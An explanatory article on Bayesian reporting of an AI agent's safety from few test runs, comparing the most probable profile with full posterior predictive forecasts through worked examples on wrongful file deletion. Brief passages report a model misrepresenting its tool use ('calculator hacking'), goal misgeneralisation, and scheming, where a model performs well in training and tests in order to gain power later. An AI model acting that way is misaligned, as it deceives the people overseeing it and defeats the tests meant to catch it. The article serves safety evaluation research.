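# Reporting an AI model's safety from few tests: the most probable profile or the full posterior prediction

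## What a safety profile is, and the two ways to report it

Before a developer releases an AI model, evaluators run it on test tasks and count how often it does something it should not, such as leaking a password or deleting a file the user wanted to keep. Somebody then has to judge from these counts how the model will behave once the public uses it, which is hard when there are few tests.

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step work on a computer by itself. The evaluator gives it 20 tasks on a copy of a company's file system and watches for one failure, deleting files when the task did not call for it. The agent never does this in the 20 runs. The company now wants to use the agent several thousand times a month.

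The evaluator can report the single most probable description of the agent, and the company can plan on that. After 20 clean runs, that description may well be that the agent never deletes the wrong files. Alternatively, the evaluator can report a probability for each possible number of wrong deletions next month, allowing for every failure rate that the 20 runs have not ruled out. The two reports are usually similar when there is plenty of relevant data, but with only 20 runs they can lead to opposite decisions. The second report also depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed before the first run.

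### What goes into a profile

A safety profile describes how often a model fails in each way that matters. The simplest kind is a list of failure rates. A failure rate is the unknown probability that one run under stated conditions ends in the unwanted behaviour. This rate is a property of the agent and its working conditions, whereas an observed result such as 0 failures in 20 runs describes only the tests. Measuring the rate exactly would take an endless series of runs.

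The list can have one entry per harm or one per prompt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ranging from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt in a test set its own unknown probability, such as the probability that the model refuses a particular harmful request. It then summarises the list by its average, its worst entry, or the number of entries above some threshold. The choice of summary matters a good deal, because a model that always refuses 99 harmful requests and always answers the hundredth has an average refusal rate of 99% but a worst entry of 0%.

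A list of failures covers only those that somebody has thought to include. GPT-5.1 showed a failure that was on no earlier list, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a different quantity, an upper bound on the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. A developer can keep testing until that bound is low enough.

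A profile can also be a choice among candidate types of model. One type might behave in use just as it does in tests. Another might have learned a goal during training that produces the intended behaviour in training and in safety tests, but different behaviour after release. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as goal misgeneralisation. Each type implies a set of failure rates, including rates under conditions that nobody has tested. An evaluator might know quite precisely how each type would behave and still have little idea which type the model is.

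### From test results to a forecast

Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to unknown quantities such as a failure rate. The evaluator starts with a probability for each possible rate, multiplies it by how probable the test results would be at that rate, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. A forecast then uses either a single rate from the resulting distribution or the whole distribution.

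| Term | Meaning | In the case of the 20 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The probabilities of the possible failure rates or profiles before the tests | How plausible 1 deletion in 10 runs was, against 1 in 1,000, before the first run |
| Likelihood | The probability of the observed results if a given rate or profile were the true one | Low for a rate of 1 in 10, close to certainty for 1 in 1,000 |
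| Posterior | The probabilities after the tests, in proportion to prior times likelihood | High rates have lost weight and low rates have gained it |
| Posterior mode (also MAP estimate) | The single most probable value or profile | Zero, if the prior treated all rates alike |
| Posterior mean | The average of the possible rates, weighted by the posterior | Above zero, because some higher rates remain possible |
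| Plug-in prediction | A forecast that treats one estimate as the true value | With zero as the estimate: no deletions, however long the agent works |
| Posterior predictive distribution | A forecast that averages over all possible profiles, weighted by the posterior | A probability for no deletion next month, for one, for two, and so on |

For one further run, the posterior predictive distribution is determined by a single probability of failure, equal to the posterior mean of the failure rate. For a thousand runs, no single failure rate reproduces the predictive distribution unless the posterior is already concentrated on one rate.

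The two ways of reporting differ most when the profiles are distinct types of agent. Suppose the posterior gives 51 percent to a type that never deletes the wrong files and 49 percent to a type that does so whenever it moves a large archive. An evaluator who reports the most probable profile predicts no losses, while one who averages over both types predicts a 49 percent chance that the agent will delete the wrong files the next time it moves a large archive.

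Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system that predicts and explains without acting, and they want it to average over competing theories of the world when it estimates harm. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, they argue, picking one is arbitrary and overconfident. The same argument applies to an evaluator with two candidate types. But the 49 percent depends on the prior, and someone who started with a different prior might get 5 percent or 80. Bengio and colleagues also concede that nobody can list every possible theory and average over them all, so in practice their system would have to approximate the result.

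### Why the tests are few

Money is the most obvious reason. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) write in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can easily use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. They designed their statistical package with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind. In *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, 666 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12,000 at list prices, or roughly $18 a run. The researchers ran each task only once per requested duration, and cost stopped them from adding agents from more developers.

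At $18 per run, a thousand runs cost $18,000 and provide information about one kind of harm under one set of conditions. Testing 20 kinds of harm would cost $360,000 if each needed its own tasks. Evaluators need repeated runs because, as Kher and colleagues stress, the same prompt can end differently each time. Their two sets of agent tasks held 15 and 27 items.

Evaluators can also save money by keeping each run short. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) stopped every run at three hours to limit costs, and 42 percent of the successes it recorded came after the first hour. These were tests of ability rather than safety, but an evaluator who stops an agent after an hour will also miss any harm it would have done later.

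Some tests cost far less. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one full pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, though a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

Somebody must then decide whether each run was a failure, and for some harms very few people can. According to SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, evaluators have so far tested scientific ability with questions that expert scientists write and, ideally, other scientists check. Once a model outperforms the best of these experts, they can no longer supply the right answers. For failures in general, a second language model can serve as a cheap grader. Li and colleagues, in their work on unseen failures, show how to use one so that the developer needs fewer verified labels, though still some.

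The last reason holds even where runs are nearly free. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and few outside evaluators have that many. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is a little under 10 percent. So "few tests" means few relative to how rare the failure is. Twenty runs are enough to catch an agent that deletes files every other time.

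### Why the prior is in dispute

When the tests are many and informative, people with different priors end up with similar posteriors, provided that none of them ruled out the truth at the start. After only 20 clean runs their posteriors still differ, because that result is not very surprising whether one expected agents of this kind to delete the wrong files almost never or to do so in one run out of 30.

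Researchers disagree about whether to use data from earlier models. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, take their prior from public results of earlier evaluations and update it on at most 31 outcomes for the system being tested. In a forecasting competition, they report an error 24.6 percent lower than that of always guessing one half, which is a weak baseline. Kher and colleagues use no data from other models.

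The GPT-5 series offers some support for both practices. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates by simulating real use, but overall their forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the preceding model, so an earlier model can be a very good guide. Yet 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, and when calculator hacking first appeared, with GPT-5.1, there was no earlier case to learn from.

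People disagree more deeply about training methods and theories of misalignment. The standard example is scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that because models are pretrained on human text, one that is helpful on the surface and scheming underneath is very improbable from the outset. The opposing argument is that if many goals would lead a model to scheme, and so give it a reason to do well in training, then good performance is weak evidence of good goals. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt sets out in numbers how he expects to change his mind.

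Testing may not settle whether an agent is harmless or scheming. Suppose that both types would pass all 20 tests. The likelihood is then the same for both, so the tests leave the odds between them unchanged, as would another 2,000 tests of the same sort. Those odds depend entirely on the prior, and only a test on which the two types would behave differently can change them.

A disputed prior is also tempting to tamper with, since a developer who wants to release a model has an interest in a mild one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which continues the work on a predictor that does not act, states that its safety argument holds relative to the posterior rather than the truth, and that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection to steer toward harmful outcomes.

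The posterior mode also depends on the prior, because it comes from the same posterior. It looks free of assumptions only when it equals the observed share of failures, which happens when the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. Luettgau and colleagues make the related point that maximum-likelihood estimation, the conventional method that requires no prior, has an assumption of uniformity built in.

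### An interval is not a forecast

People who discuss AI evaluation often confuse the question of whether to state uncertainty with the question of whether to forecast from one profile or all of them.

Most of the recent criticism is about the failure to state uncertainty. Luettgau and colleagues observe that most evaluation reports give only point estimates. They imagine a rule under which a score above 25 percent on some dangerous-capability test counts as alarming, and ask whether anybody would treat 24.9 percent as harmless and 25.1 percent as a risk. When reports do include error bars, the bars are often wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem and therefore needs large samples, gives error bars that are far too short with fewer than a few hundred data points.

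The usual remedy is a better interval. A credible interval is a range that contains the failure rate with a stated posterior probability, so it requires a prior. A confidence limit, which doesn't require one, is a bound from a procedure that is right in a stated share of repeated tests. Either would improve most reports, but both describe the failure rate, and the company wants a forecast of deletions. For the 20 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates alike gives a most probable rate of zero, a 95 percent credible interval from zero to about 13 percent, and an expected total of about 45 deletions in the next 1,000 uses. A manager who has only the zero and the interval could multiply 1,000 by either end and plan for no deletions or for 130, with no rule for choosing between them. Most people in that position will use the headline estimate, which makes their forecast a plug-in prediction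 even though the report includes an interval.

Plug-in predictions are common in careful work too. Williams and colleagues use the rate of each misbehaviour in their simulated conversations as the forecast for real use. When samples are very large and failures are not too rare, averaging over the sampling uncertainty would barely change the forecast.

A plug-in prediction still allows for chance. Somebody who plugs in a failure rate of 1 percent expects about 10 failures in 1,000 uses and would not be surprised by 7 or 14. But the prediction ignores the possibility that the rate is not 1 percent. Over thousands of uses, this omission matters much more than ordinary luck. Good and bad luck largely cancel out relative to the total number of uses, but every use shares the same unknown failure rate, so an estimate that is too low is too low for all of them.

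## Calculating both reports from a handful of tests

The same short calculation produces both reports on the file-handling agent. The agent has finished 20 runs without deleting a file it should have kept. The company wants to know what to expect from the next 100 uses, which is about a day's use at several thousand a month.

The calculation makes a strong assumption: every run, in testing and in use, has the same unknown probability θ of ending in a wrong deletion, and the runs are independent once θ is fixed. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) calls such runs exchangeable, which means that their order doesn't matter, so a failure in run 3 counts the same as one in run 18. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, made the same calculation for the software that shuts down a nuclear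 reactor. They call independence an idealisation, though a reasonable one for a system that has to act only rarely. It is less reasonable for an agent that works through the same badly labelled archive all morning, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. The calculations here keep the assumption throughout, and dependent or unrepresentative tests need separate treatment.

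Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on the grader. Kher and colleagues note that if a language model judges the runs and sometimes errs at random, θ describes the agent and its judge together.

### From the prior to the posterior

For a known failure rate, the probability of k failures in n runs is binomial:

P(k failures in n runs, given θ) = C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k failures can fall among n runs. With no failures in 20 runs, the formula reduces to (1 − θ)²⁰. This is the likelihood, and it shows how little the tests have ruled out. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would produce 20 clean runs 82% of the time, one with a rate of 5% would do so 36% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% about 1% of the time.

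The evaluator also needs a prior. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The evaluator picks two positive numbers, a and b, to express what seemed plausible before testing. Dividing by a constant, the Beta function B(a, b), makes the total probability equal one. With a = b = 1, the density is flat, so all failure rates are equally likely before testing. The calculations below use this uniform prior because it is simple, and a different prior would give different numbers.

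The Beta distribution is convenient because it has the same form as the likelihood. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

In other words, the evaluator adds the failures to a and the clean runs to b.

For the agent, a uniform prior and 20 clean runs give a Beta(1, 21) posterior with density 21(1 − θ)²⁰, which is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ increases.

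- The posterior mode is (a + k − 1) / (a + b + n − 2), which is 0/20, or zero.
- The posterior mean is (a + k) / (a + b + n), which is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

With a uniform prior, the mode is the observed share of failures. The mean is the share after adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean run to the record, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. The extra pair makes a great difference to forecasts, but *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that sorting language models by this posterior mean gives the same order as sorting them by average accuracy.

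### The forecast for 100 uses

If θ were known, the number of failures in m future runs would again be binomial. Since it is unknown, the evaluator works out the binomial forecast at every possible θ, weights each by the posterior density there, and adds them up. The sum is an integral over powers of θ and 1 − θ, and so it is one more Beta function:

P(j failures in m future runs) = C(m, j) × B(a + k + j, b + n − k + m − j) / B(a + k, b + n − k)

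This is the beta-binomial distribution, the posterior predictive distribution for this model. A simple integral gives the probability of no failures in the next 100 uses. The chance of no failures in 100 uses at failure rate θ is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, the posterior density is 21(1 − θ)²⁰, and the integral of their product from 0 to 1 is 21/121, or 17.4%. The predictive probability of at least one wrong deletion is therefore 1 − 21/121, or about 83%.

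Researchers already use the same ratio of Beta functions on language models. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses it to calculate the probability that an AI system succeeds in all k attempts, and *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses it to calculate the probability that a model solves a mathematics problem at least once in many further attempts.

The plug-in predictions are easier to calculate. With the mode, the chance of no deletions in a hundred runs is 1¹⁰⁰, so the forecast is a 0% chance of any deletion. With the mean, it is (21/22)¹⁰⁰, a little under 1%, so the forecast is a 99% chance of at least one.

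| Next 100 uses, after 0 failures in 20 runs | Averaging over all rates | Plugging in the mode | Plugging in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one deletion | 83% | 0% | 99% |
| Expected number of deletions | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Most probable number | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Probability of more than 10 | 11% | 0% | 0.6% |

The mean failure rate gives the exact expected number of failures, because that number is proportional to the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures after release in this way, multiplying the expected number of queries by the observed failure rate. This works well once testing has produced some failures. After 20 clean runs, however, the observed rate is zero, so the forecast is zero failures for any number of queries.

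A company may care about more than the expected number of lost files. Suppose its IT staff can restore at most 10 files a day from backup. The probability of losing more than that in a day is 11%, but an evaluator who plugs in the mean gets 0.6%, about 19 times too low. Using the mean overstates the chance of losing any files and badly understates the chance of losing many, because it ignores both the very safe and the very unsafe agents that could have passed the tests.

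### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The chance of surviving 100 uses falls steeply at first as the failure rate rises, then flattens out. It is 100% at a failure rate of zero, 37% at 1%, 13% at 2% and 1% at 4.5%. This curve is convex, and the average of a convex curve over a spread of inputs is at least as high as its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality).

An example with two possible rates shows this. If an agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 1 in 11, its average failure rate is 1/22, the same as before. Its chance of surviving 100 uses is at least 50%, because there is a 50% chance that it never fails. An agent with a known failure rate of 1/22 would have only about a 1% chance. High failure rates can't push the chance of survival below zero, so they don't cancel out what the low rates contribute.

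The same happens in the posterior for 20 clean runs. Failure rates below 1% have a probability of only 19%, yet they account for about 70% of the chance that 100 new runs would all be clean. Using only the mean rate ignores these low rates and so overstates the chance of at least one failure.

The error from the mode has another cause. Using the mode sets the failure rate to zero, the only rate at which the agent would never fail, however much it was used. Under a uniform prior, the posterior doesn't support the claim that failure is impossible. Its density is highest at zero, but the probability that the rate is exactly zero is zero, as it is for any other single value. Someone who thinks the agent may be incapable of this failure would need a different model, whose prior puts positive probability on a rate of exactly zero.

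Convexity also biases estimates made without a prior. Agent benchmarks often report the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and the obvious estimate is the observed success rate raised to the power k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average, whereas using the posterior mean makes survival look too unlikely. The errors run in opposite directions because the benchmark estimate varies around a fixed true rate from one batch of tests to another, while the Bayesian evaluator has a single posterior mean with the possible true rates spread around it.

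The benchmark error can be very large with few runs. If an agent's true failure rate is 5%, it has a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 uses. About 36% of evaluators who gave it 20 runs would see no failures and, using the observed failure rate of zero, would report a 100% chance of survival. The average reported chance across all evaluators would be about 36%.

An unbiased alternative is the share of all groups of k observed runs in which every run succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each, knowingly reports the biased version instead because it stays above zero for a task with some successes but fewer than k. The unbiased estimate also needs at least k runs. With only 20 runs, no unbiased estimate exists for 100 uses, because the average of anything calculated from 20 runs is a polynomial in θ of degree at most 20,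 and (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ has degree 100. An evaluator in that position has to plug in a value for θ or average over a prior.

### From one run to a hundred

For a single future run, the posterior mean and the full predictive distribution give the same probability of failure. If the failure rate is θ, the run fails with probability θ, and averaging this over the posterior gives the posterior mean, whatever the prior. In the example both methods give 1/22, while the mode gives zero. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) gives the same reason why Laplace's answer stays short of certainty even when every trial so far has succeeded. His answer is a probability for the next trial that allows for not knowing the rate, whereas using the observed share as a forecast does not.

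The predictive probability that two runs are both clean is 21/23, or 91.3%, which is slightly higher than the (21/22)², or 91.1%, obtained by plugging in the posterior mean. The difference equals the posterior variance of θ.

To find the probability that all 100 uses are clean, we can multiply the probabilities for each use. The first use is clean with probability 21/22. If it is, the agent has 21 clean runs, so the probability for the second is 22/23, then 23/24, and so on up to 120/121. Most of the terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, leaving 21/121. Each clean use is further evidence that the failure rate is low, so after 99 of them the chance of failure on the next use has dropped from 1 in 22 to 1 in 121. An evaluator who plugs in the mean keeps it at 1 in 22 throughout, ignoring the evidence from those clean uses. A failure on the first use would instead raise the chance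 of failure on the second to 2/23.

So the gap arises because several future runs share one unknown rate. Ergun and colleagues split the variance of the next outcome into ordinary chance and uncertainty about the rate. They show that the two parts always add up to the variance the outcome would have if the rate were known to equal its mean, so a forecast for one run does not show how unsure the evaluator is about the rate. In the agent's case, uncertainty about the rate makes up about 4% of the variance for one use but 82% for the total over 100 uses, because the part due to chance grows in proportion to the number of uses and the part due to the shared rate grows with the square of that number.

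### One failure, or a hundred times the data

Changing the test results while keeping the uniform prior and the 100 future uses shows when the choice of report matters.

| Test result | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | At least one failure: averaging over all rates | Plugging in the mode | Plugging in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 82.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 9.1% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
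| 0 in 2,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 0% | 4.9% |

With one failure in 20 runs, the posterior is Beta(2, 20). *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that after one failure in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability n/(n + 2), which here is 20/22. The mode is no longer zero, and plugging it in now overstates the chance of at least one failure, as plugging in the mean does. All three forecasts make a deletion very likely, so a manager who only asks whether one will happen can use any of them.

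The mode still predicts far too few deletions. Its expected total is 5, compared with 9.1 under the full calculation, and it gives a 1% chance of more than 10 deletions, compared with 34%. An evaluator who compared the methods only on the chance of any failure would have missed this difference.

It also takes many clean runs to make up for one failure. The agent would need 71 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the forecast back to where it was after 20 clean runs. Littlewood and Wright find the same pattern on a larger scale. After 4,602 clean demands on the reactor software, a uniform prior gives an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. If one demand fails along the way, it takes 9,681 demands in total to reach the same 82%. They think a failed test should count against a system in this way, rather than merely cancel its earlier successes.

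The mode is zero after 2,000 runs with no failures, just as it was after 20. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) points out that two software controllers for spacecraft or aircraft can both have perfect records and deserve very different confidence. Its example of a requirement is a safe landing at least 95% of the time. If we apply that standard to the agent with a uniform prior, the probability that the agent meets it is 66% after 20 clean runs and nearly 100% after 2,000.

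Plugging in the mean now gives 4.9%, close to the full posterior's 4.8%. The possible rates still differ by large factors, but nearly all are so low that the survival curve is close to a straight line over 100 uses. *Posterior Predictive Inference*, a textbook chapter, shows the same convergence where the observed share isn't zero. After 3 boys in 10 births, plugging in 30% gives about a 2% chance that boys will outnumber girls in the next 20, while averaging over the posterior from a uniform prior gives about 13%. After 160 births with the same share of boys, the two forecasts differ by only a percentage point or two.

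How much test data is enough depends on how many future uses the company wants to predict. After n clean runs and with a uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(m + n + 1), which reaches one half when the agent has been used about as many times as it was tested. For the agent with 2,000 clean runs, the risk is 4.8% over 100 uses. Over 5,000 uses, a month or two at this company, it is 71%, whereas using only the posterior mean failure rate gives 92%. Over about 9,500 uses, the risk is 83%, the same as for the agent with 20 clean runs over 100 uses.

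## Choosing one value or one profile to stand for the rest

An evaluator who has worked out the whole posterior may still have to report one number. A table that compares 30 models has room for only one or two figures per model. Researchers also usually rank language models by a single score, as Xiao, Su and colleagues observe in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025). *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (Vehtari, 2021) notes that some decisions require a single value. For example, the company has to choose one number for how many files a day its backup system can restore.

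The observed share of failures needs no prior, anyone with the test log can recalculate it, and a developer who wants a mild result has little room to adjust it. If the report gives the counts, such as 0 failures in 20 runs rather than 0%, readers with other priors can also calculate their own posteriors, because the two counts contain all the information from the tests if the runs are exchangeable.

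Models' scores are comparable only if their tests are about equally difficult. Xiao and colleagues imagine two models that each answer one of two questions correctly, but not the same one. Both score 50%, but their performance doesn't look equal if 90% of other models can answer the first question and only 20% can answer the second. Similarly, an agent that left every file alone in 20 tidy folders would score the same as one that did so in 20 chaotic folders.

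The observed share correctly describes the test results. But when the company uses it for planning, it becomes an estimate of the failure rate, and another estimate may serve the company better.

### Every summary minimises some loss

A loss function measures how bad it is to report one failure rate when the true rate is another. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, trace how a few axioms about consistent preferences lead to a single decision rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest average loss over the posterior. Reporting a number is a decision of this kind, so the evaluator needs the whole posterior even to pick one value from it. Each of the usual summaries is the best choice under a different loss function. For the agent with 20 clean runs and a uniform prior, these summaries range from zero to 13%.

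| Summary | Loss it minimises | Value after 0 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Every miss is equally bad, however small | 0 |
| Median | Proportional to the error | 3.2% |
| Mean | Proportional to the square of the error | 4.5% |
| 90% quantile | Proportional to the error, with underestimates 9 times as costly as overestimates | 10.4% |
| 95% quantile | Proportional to the error, with underestimates 19 times as costly as overestimates | 13.3% |

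To see why the best report is a quantile, suppose the evaluator raises the reported rate slightly. This makes the report worse by one unit if the true rate is lower and better by c units if it is higher, where c is how many times worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Raising the report improves it on average until the probability that the true rate is lower reaches c/(1 + c). This gives the median when c = 1 and the 90th percentile when c = 9. The mean is higher than the median here because squaring the error makes a miss of 10 percentage points a hundred times as bad as a miss of 1 point, so the unlikely high rates count for more.

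A company that expects too few wrong deletions loses files, which normally costs more than the unused backup capacity it would pay for if it expected too many. If a missing restore slot costs nine times as much as an idle one, the company should plan for 11 wrong deletions in the next 100 uses, the 90% quantile of the posterior predictive distribution. Plugging in the mean failure rate would give 7.

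The company can set this cost ratio without knowing any statistics, but the report has to include it. Otherwise, a reader who sees 10.4% under the heading "failure rate" will take it for a finding about the agent and compare it with figures from evaluators who used another ratio. Vehtari says that an application sometimes justifies one of the standard losses, but that people mostly use the corresponding estimates just to show where a distribution lies.

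The mode, or most probable value, minimises zero-one loss, which treats every wrong estimate as equally bad. Under this loss, reporting a failure rate of zero is as bad for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time as for one that fails half the time. Choosing the most probable rate therefore implies that the size of an error doesn't matter, and few companies would agree.

Since an exact hit has probability zero, the loss needs some tolerance. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, set the loss to zero when the estimate lies within a small distance of the truth and to one otherwise. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the best estimate for the agent is 1%. This estimate covers rates from zero to 2%, so it has a 35% chance of being within the tolerance, compared with 19% for an estimate of zero. As the tolerance shrinks, the best estimate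 moves down to zero, the mode.

This limit does not hold for every posterior, although textbooks commonly treat it as a general result. Bassett and Deride construct a counterexample, a posterior with one sharp peak and an endless row of slightly lower, flat-topped bumps. As the tolerance shrinks, the best estimates stay among the bumps and never approach the peak. Bassett and Deride also give a condition on the posterior that rules out such cases.

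Zero-one loss suits diagnosis. If engineers know that an agent has one of several bugs, each with its own repair, and a wrong repair achieves nothing, they should start with the most probable bug.

### The most probable rate depends on the scale

The mode also changes when the evaluator expresses the same quantity on another scale. Statisticians often convert a failure rate θ to log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which are zero for an even chance and fall without limit as θ approaches zero. The posterior gives any range of failure rates the same probability on both scales. But its density is probability per unit of scale, and log-odds stretch the region near θ = 0, so the density peaks at a different failure rate.

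Changing from the failure rate θ to its log-odds multiplies the density at each rate by θ(1 − θ). For the agent, 21(1 − θ)²⁰ becomes 21θ(1 − θ)²¹, which peaks at θ = 1/22, or about 4.5%. The most probable failure rate is therefore zero on the original scale and about 4.5% on the log-odds scale.

Bob Carpenter shows this effect with working code in a case study for Stan, a program for Bayesian calculations. After 4 successes in 10 trials, with a uniform prior, the mode is 40% on the probability scale and 41.7% on the log-odds scale. He concludes that posterior modes are side effects of the parameterisation and not true Bayesian quantities. The shift is small in his example, but it can be very large for an agent with no recorded failures. The next table gives each summary of the agent's posterior, calculated on the scale in the first column, then converted back to a failure rate.

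| Scale | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Log-odds of failure | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Average number of runs per failure | 9.1% | 3.2% | 0 |
| Chance that the next 100 uses are all clean | 100% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

The mode in the last row is correct, although it looks absurd. An agent with a failure rate above 4.5% has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 uses without a deletion. The posterior gives such rates a total probability of 38%, and all of that probability falls on survival chances below 1%, where the density is highest. The most probable chance of survival is therefore zero, even though the most probable failure rate is also zero.

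The same thing happens with much larger models. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) points out that if researchers fit a model by finding its most probable parameters, its predictions can change dramatically depending on how they parameterized it.

The median and the other quantiles are the same in every row because stretching the scale doesn't change how much probability lies on each side of them.

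Posterior means can also change with the scale used for averaging. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) raises this objection to posterior means as well as modes. Carpenter reports that the mean stays the same when the scale changes, but that claim is about averaging the same quantity after sampling on a different scale. The average failure rate is 4.5% whether a program samples probabilities or log-odds, but averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a rate gives 2.7%. The average number of runs per failure is infinite, because the posterior puts too much probability on rates very close to zero.

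*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (Cerquides, 2021) proposes a mode that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. It defines the distance between two rates by how easily data could tell them apart, so 0% and 10% are further apart than 50% and 60%. The mode is the rate with the most probability per unit of this distance, which for the agent is 1/42, or 2.4%. Choosing this mode still amounts to using zero-one loss.

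Vehtari would instead choose the value by comparing predictions, which also makes the scale irrelevant. One version selects the failure rate whose forecast loses the least information relative to the full posterior predictive distribution. For pass-or-fail runs, this rate is the posterior mean. The comparison can also be reversed or made symmetric, and the choice matters when data are scarce. After 0 events in 10 trials, with a prior that favours extreme rates, Vehtari gets 4.5% from the first version, 1.4% from the reverse and 3.1% from the symmetric one.

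Even the single value that loses the least information can give a poor forecast. For the agent, that value is a deletion rate of 1/22 for any number of future uses, which overstates the chance of at least one deletion in the next 100 uses. A rate of 1.7% would match the 83% chance that averaging gives, but it would predict 1.7 deletions in those 100 uses instead of 4.5.

### Three candidate profiles

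The scale problem does not arise for a list of separate profiles, because the list has no scale to change. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) calls the problem subtle for this reason, and says that dividing the possibilities into meaningful discrete cases resolves it in a real application.

Suppose the evaluator knows from earlier work of three kinds of file-handling agent. Careful agents delete the wrong files in 0.1% of runs, sloppy ones in 2% and reckless ones in 20%. The new agent completes its 20 runs without deleting any wrong files.

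| Profile | Failure rate | Prior | Chance of 20 clean runs | Posterior | Chance of a deletion in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1% | 0.6 | 98% | 0.745 | 9.5% |
| Sloppy | 2% | 0.3 | 67% | 0.254 | 87% |
| Reckless | 20% | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.001 | Almost 100% |

The prior times the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.588 for careful, 0.200 for sloppy and 0.001 for reckless. Dividing each by their total, 0.790, gives the posterior. The tests almost rule out the reckless profile, but the odds of careful over sloppy rise only from 2 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

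An evaluator who reports the most probable profile predicts a 9.5% chance of at least one deletion in 100 uses. Averaging over all three profiles gives about 29%:

0.745 × 9.5% + 0.254 × 87% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 29%

Three quarters of this comes from the sloppy profile, which the first report leaves out. A company that accepts risks of up to 20% would release the agent based on the first report but hold it back based on the other.

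*Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (2012) confirms that for a finite list, the most probable entry is the best choice under zero-one loss. Naming the careful profile therefore gives the evaluator the lowest chance of naming the wrong one, about one in four. The best choice can change if the loss depends on the size of the error in the failure rate. The sloppy profile becomes the best single profile to report once the loss weights underestimates more than about three times as heavily as overestimates.

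With discrete profiles, the mode also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list. Suppose that careful agents come in three varieties that differ only in how they name their backup folders. If each variety is listed separately with a third of the careful profile's prior, each has a posterior of 0.248, and the sloppy profile, at 0.254, becomes the most probable. The chance of a deletion predicted from the most probable profile then jumps from 9.5% to 87%, although the agent and the tests are the same, while the average over all the profiles stays at 29%.

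Averaging is sometimes the less cautious choice. If the agent had failed once in its 20 runs, the posterior would be 0.119 for careful, 0.823 for sloppy and 0.058 for reckless. The most probable profile would give an 87% chance of a deletion, and the average would give 78%. After 200 clean runs, the two estimates hardly differ, at 9.5% for the most probable profile and 10.3% for the average.

### Averaging the profiles or listing them

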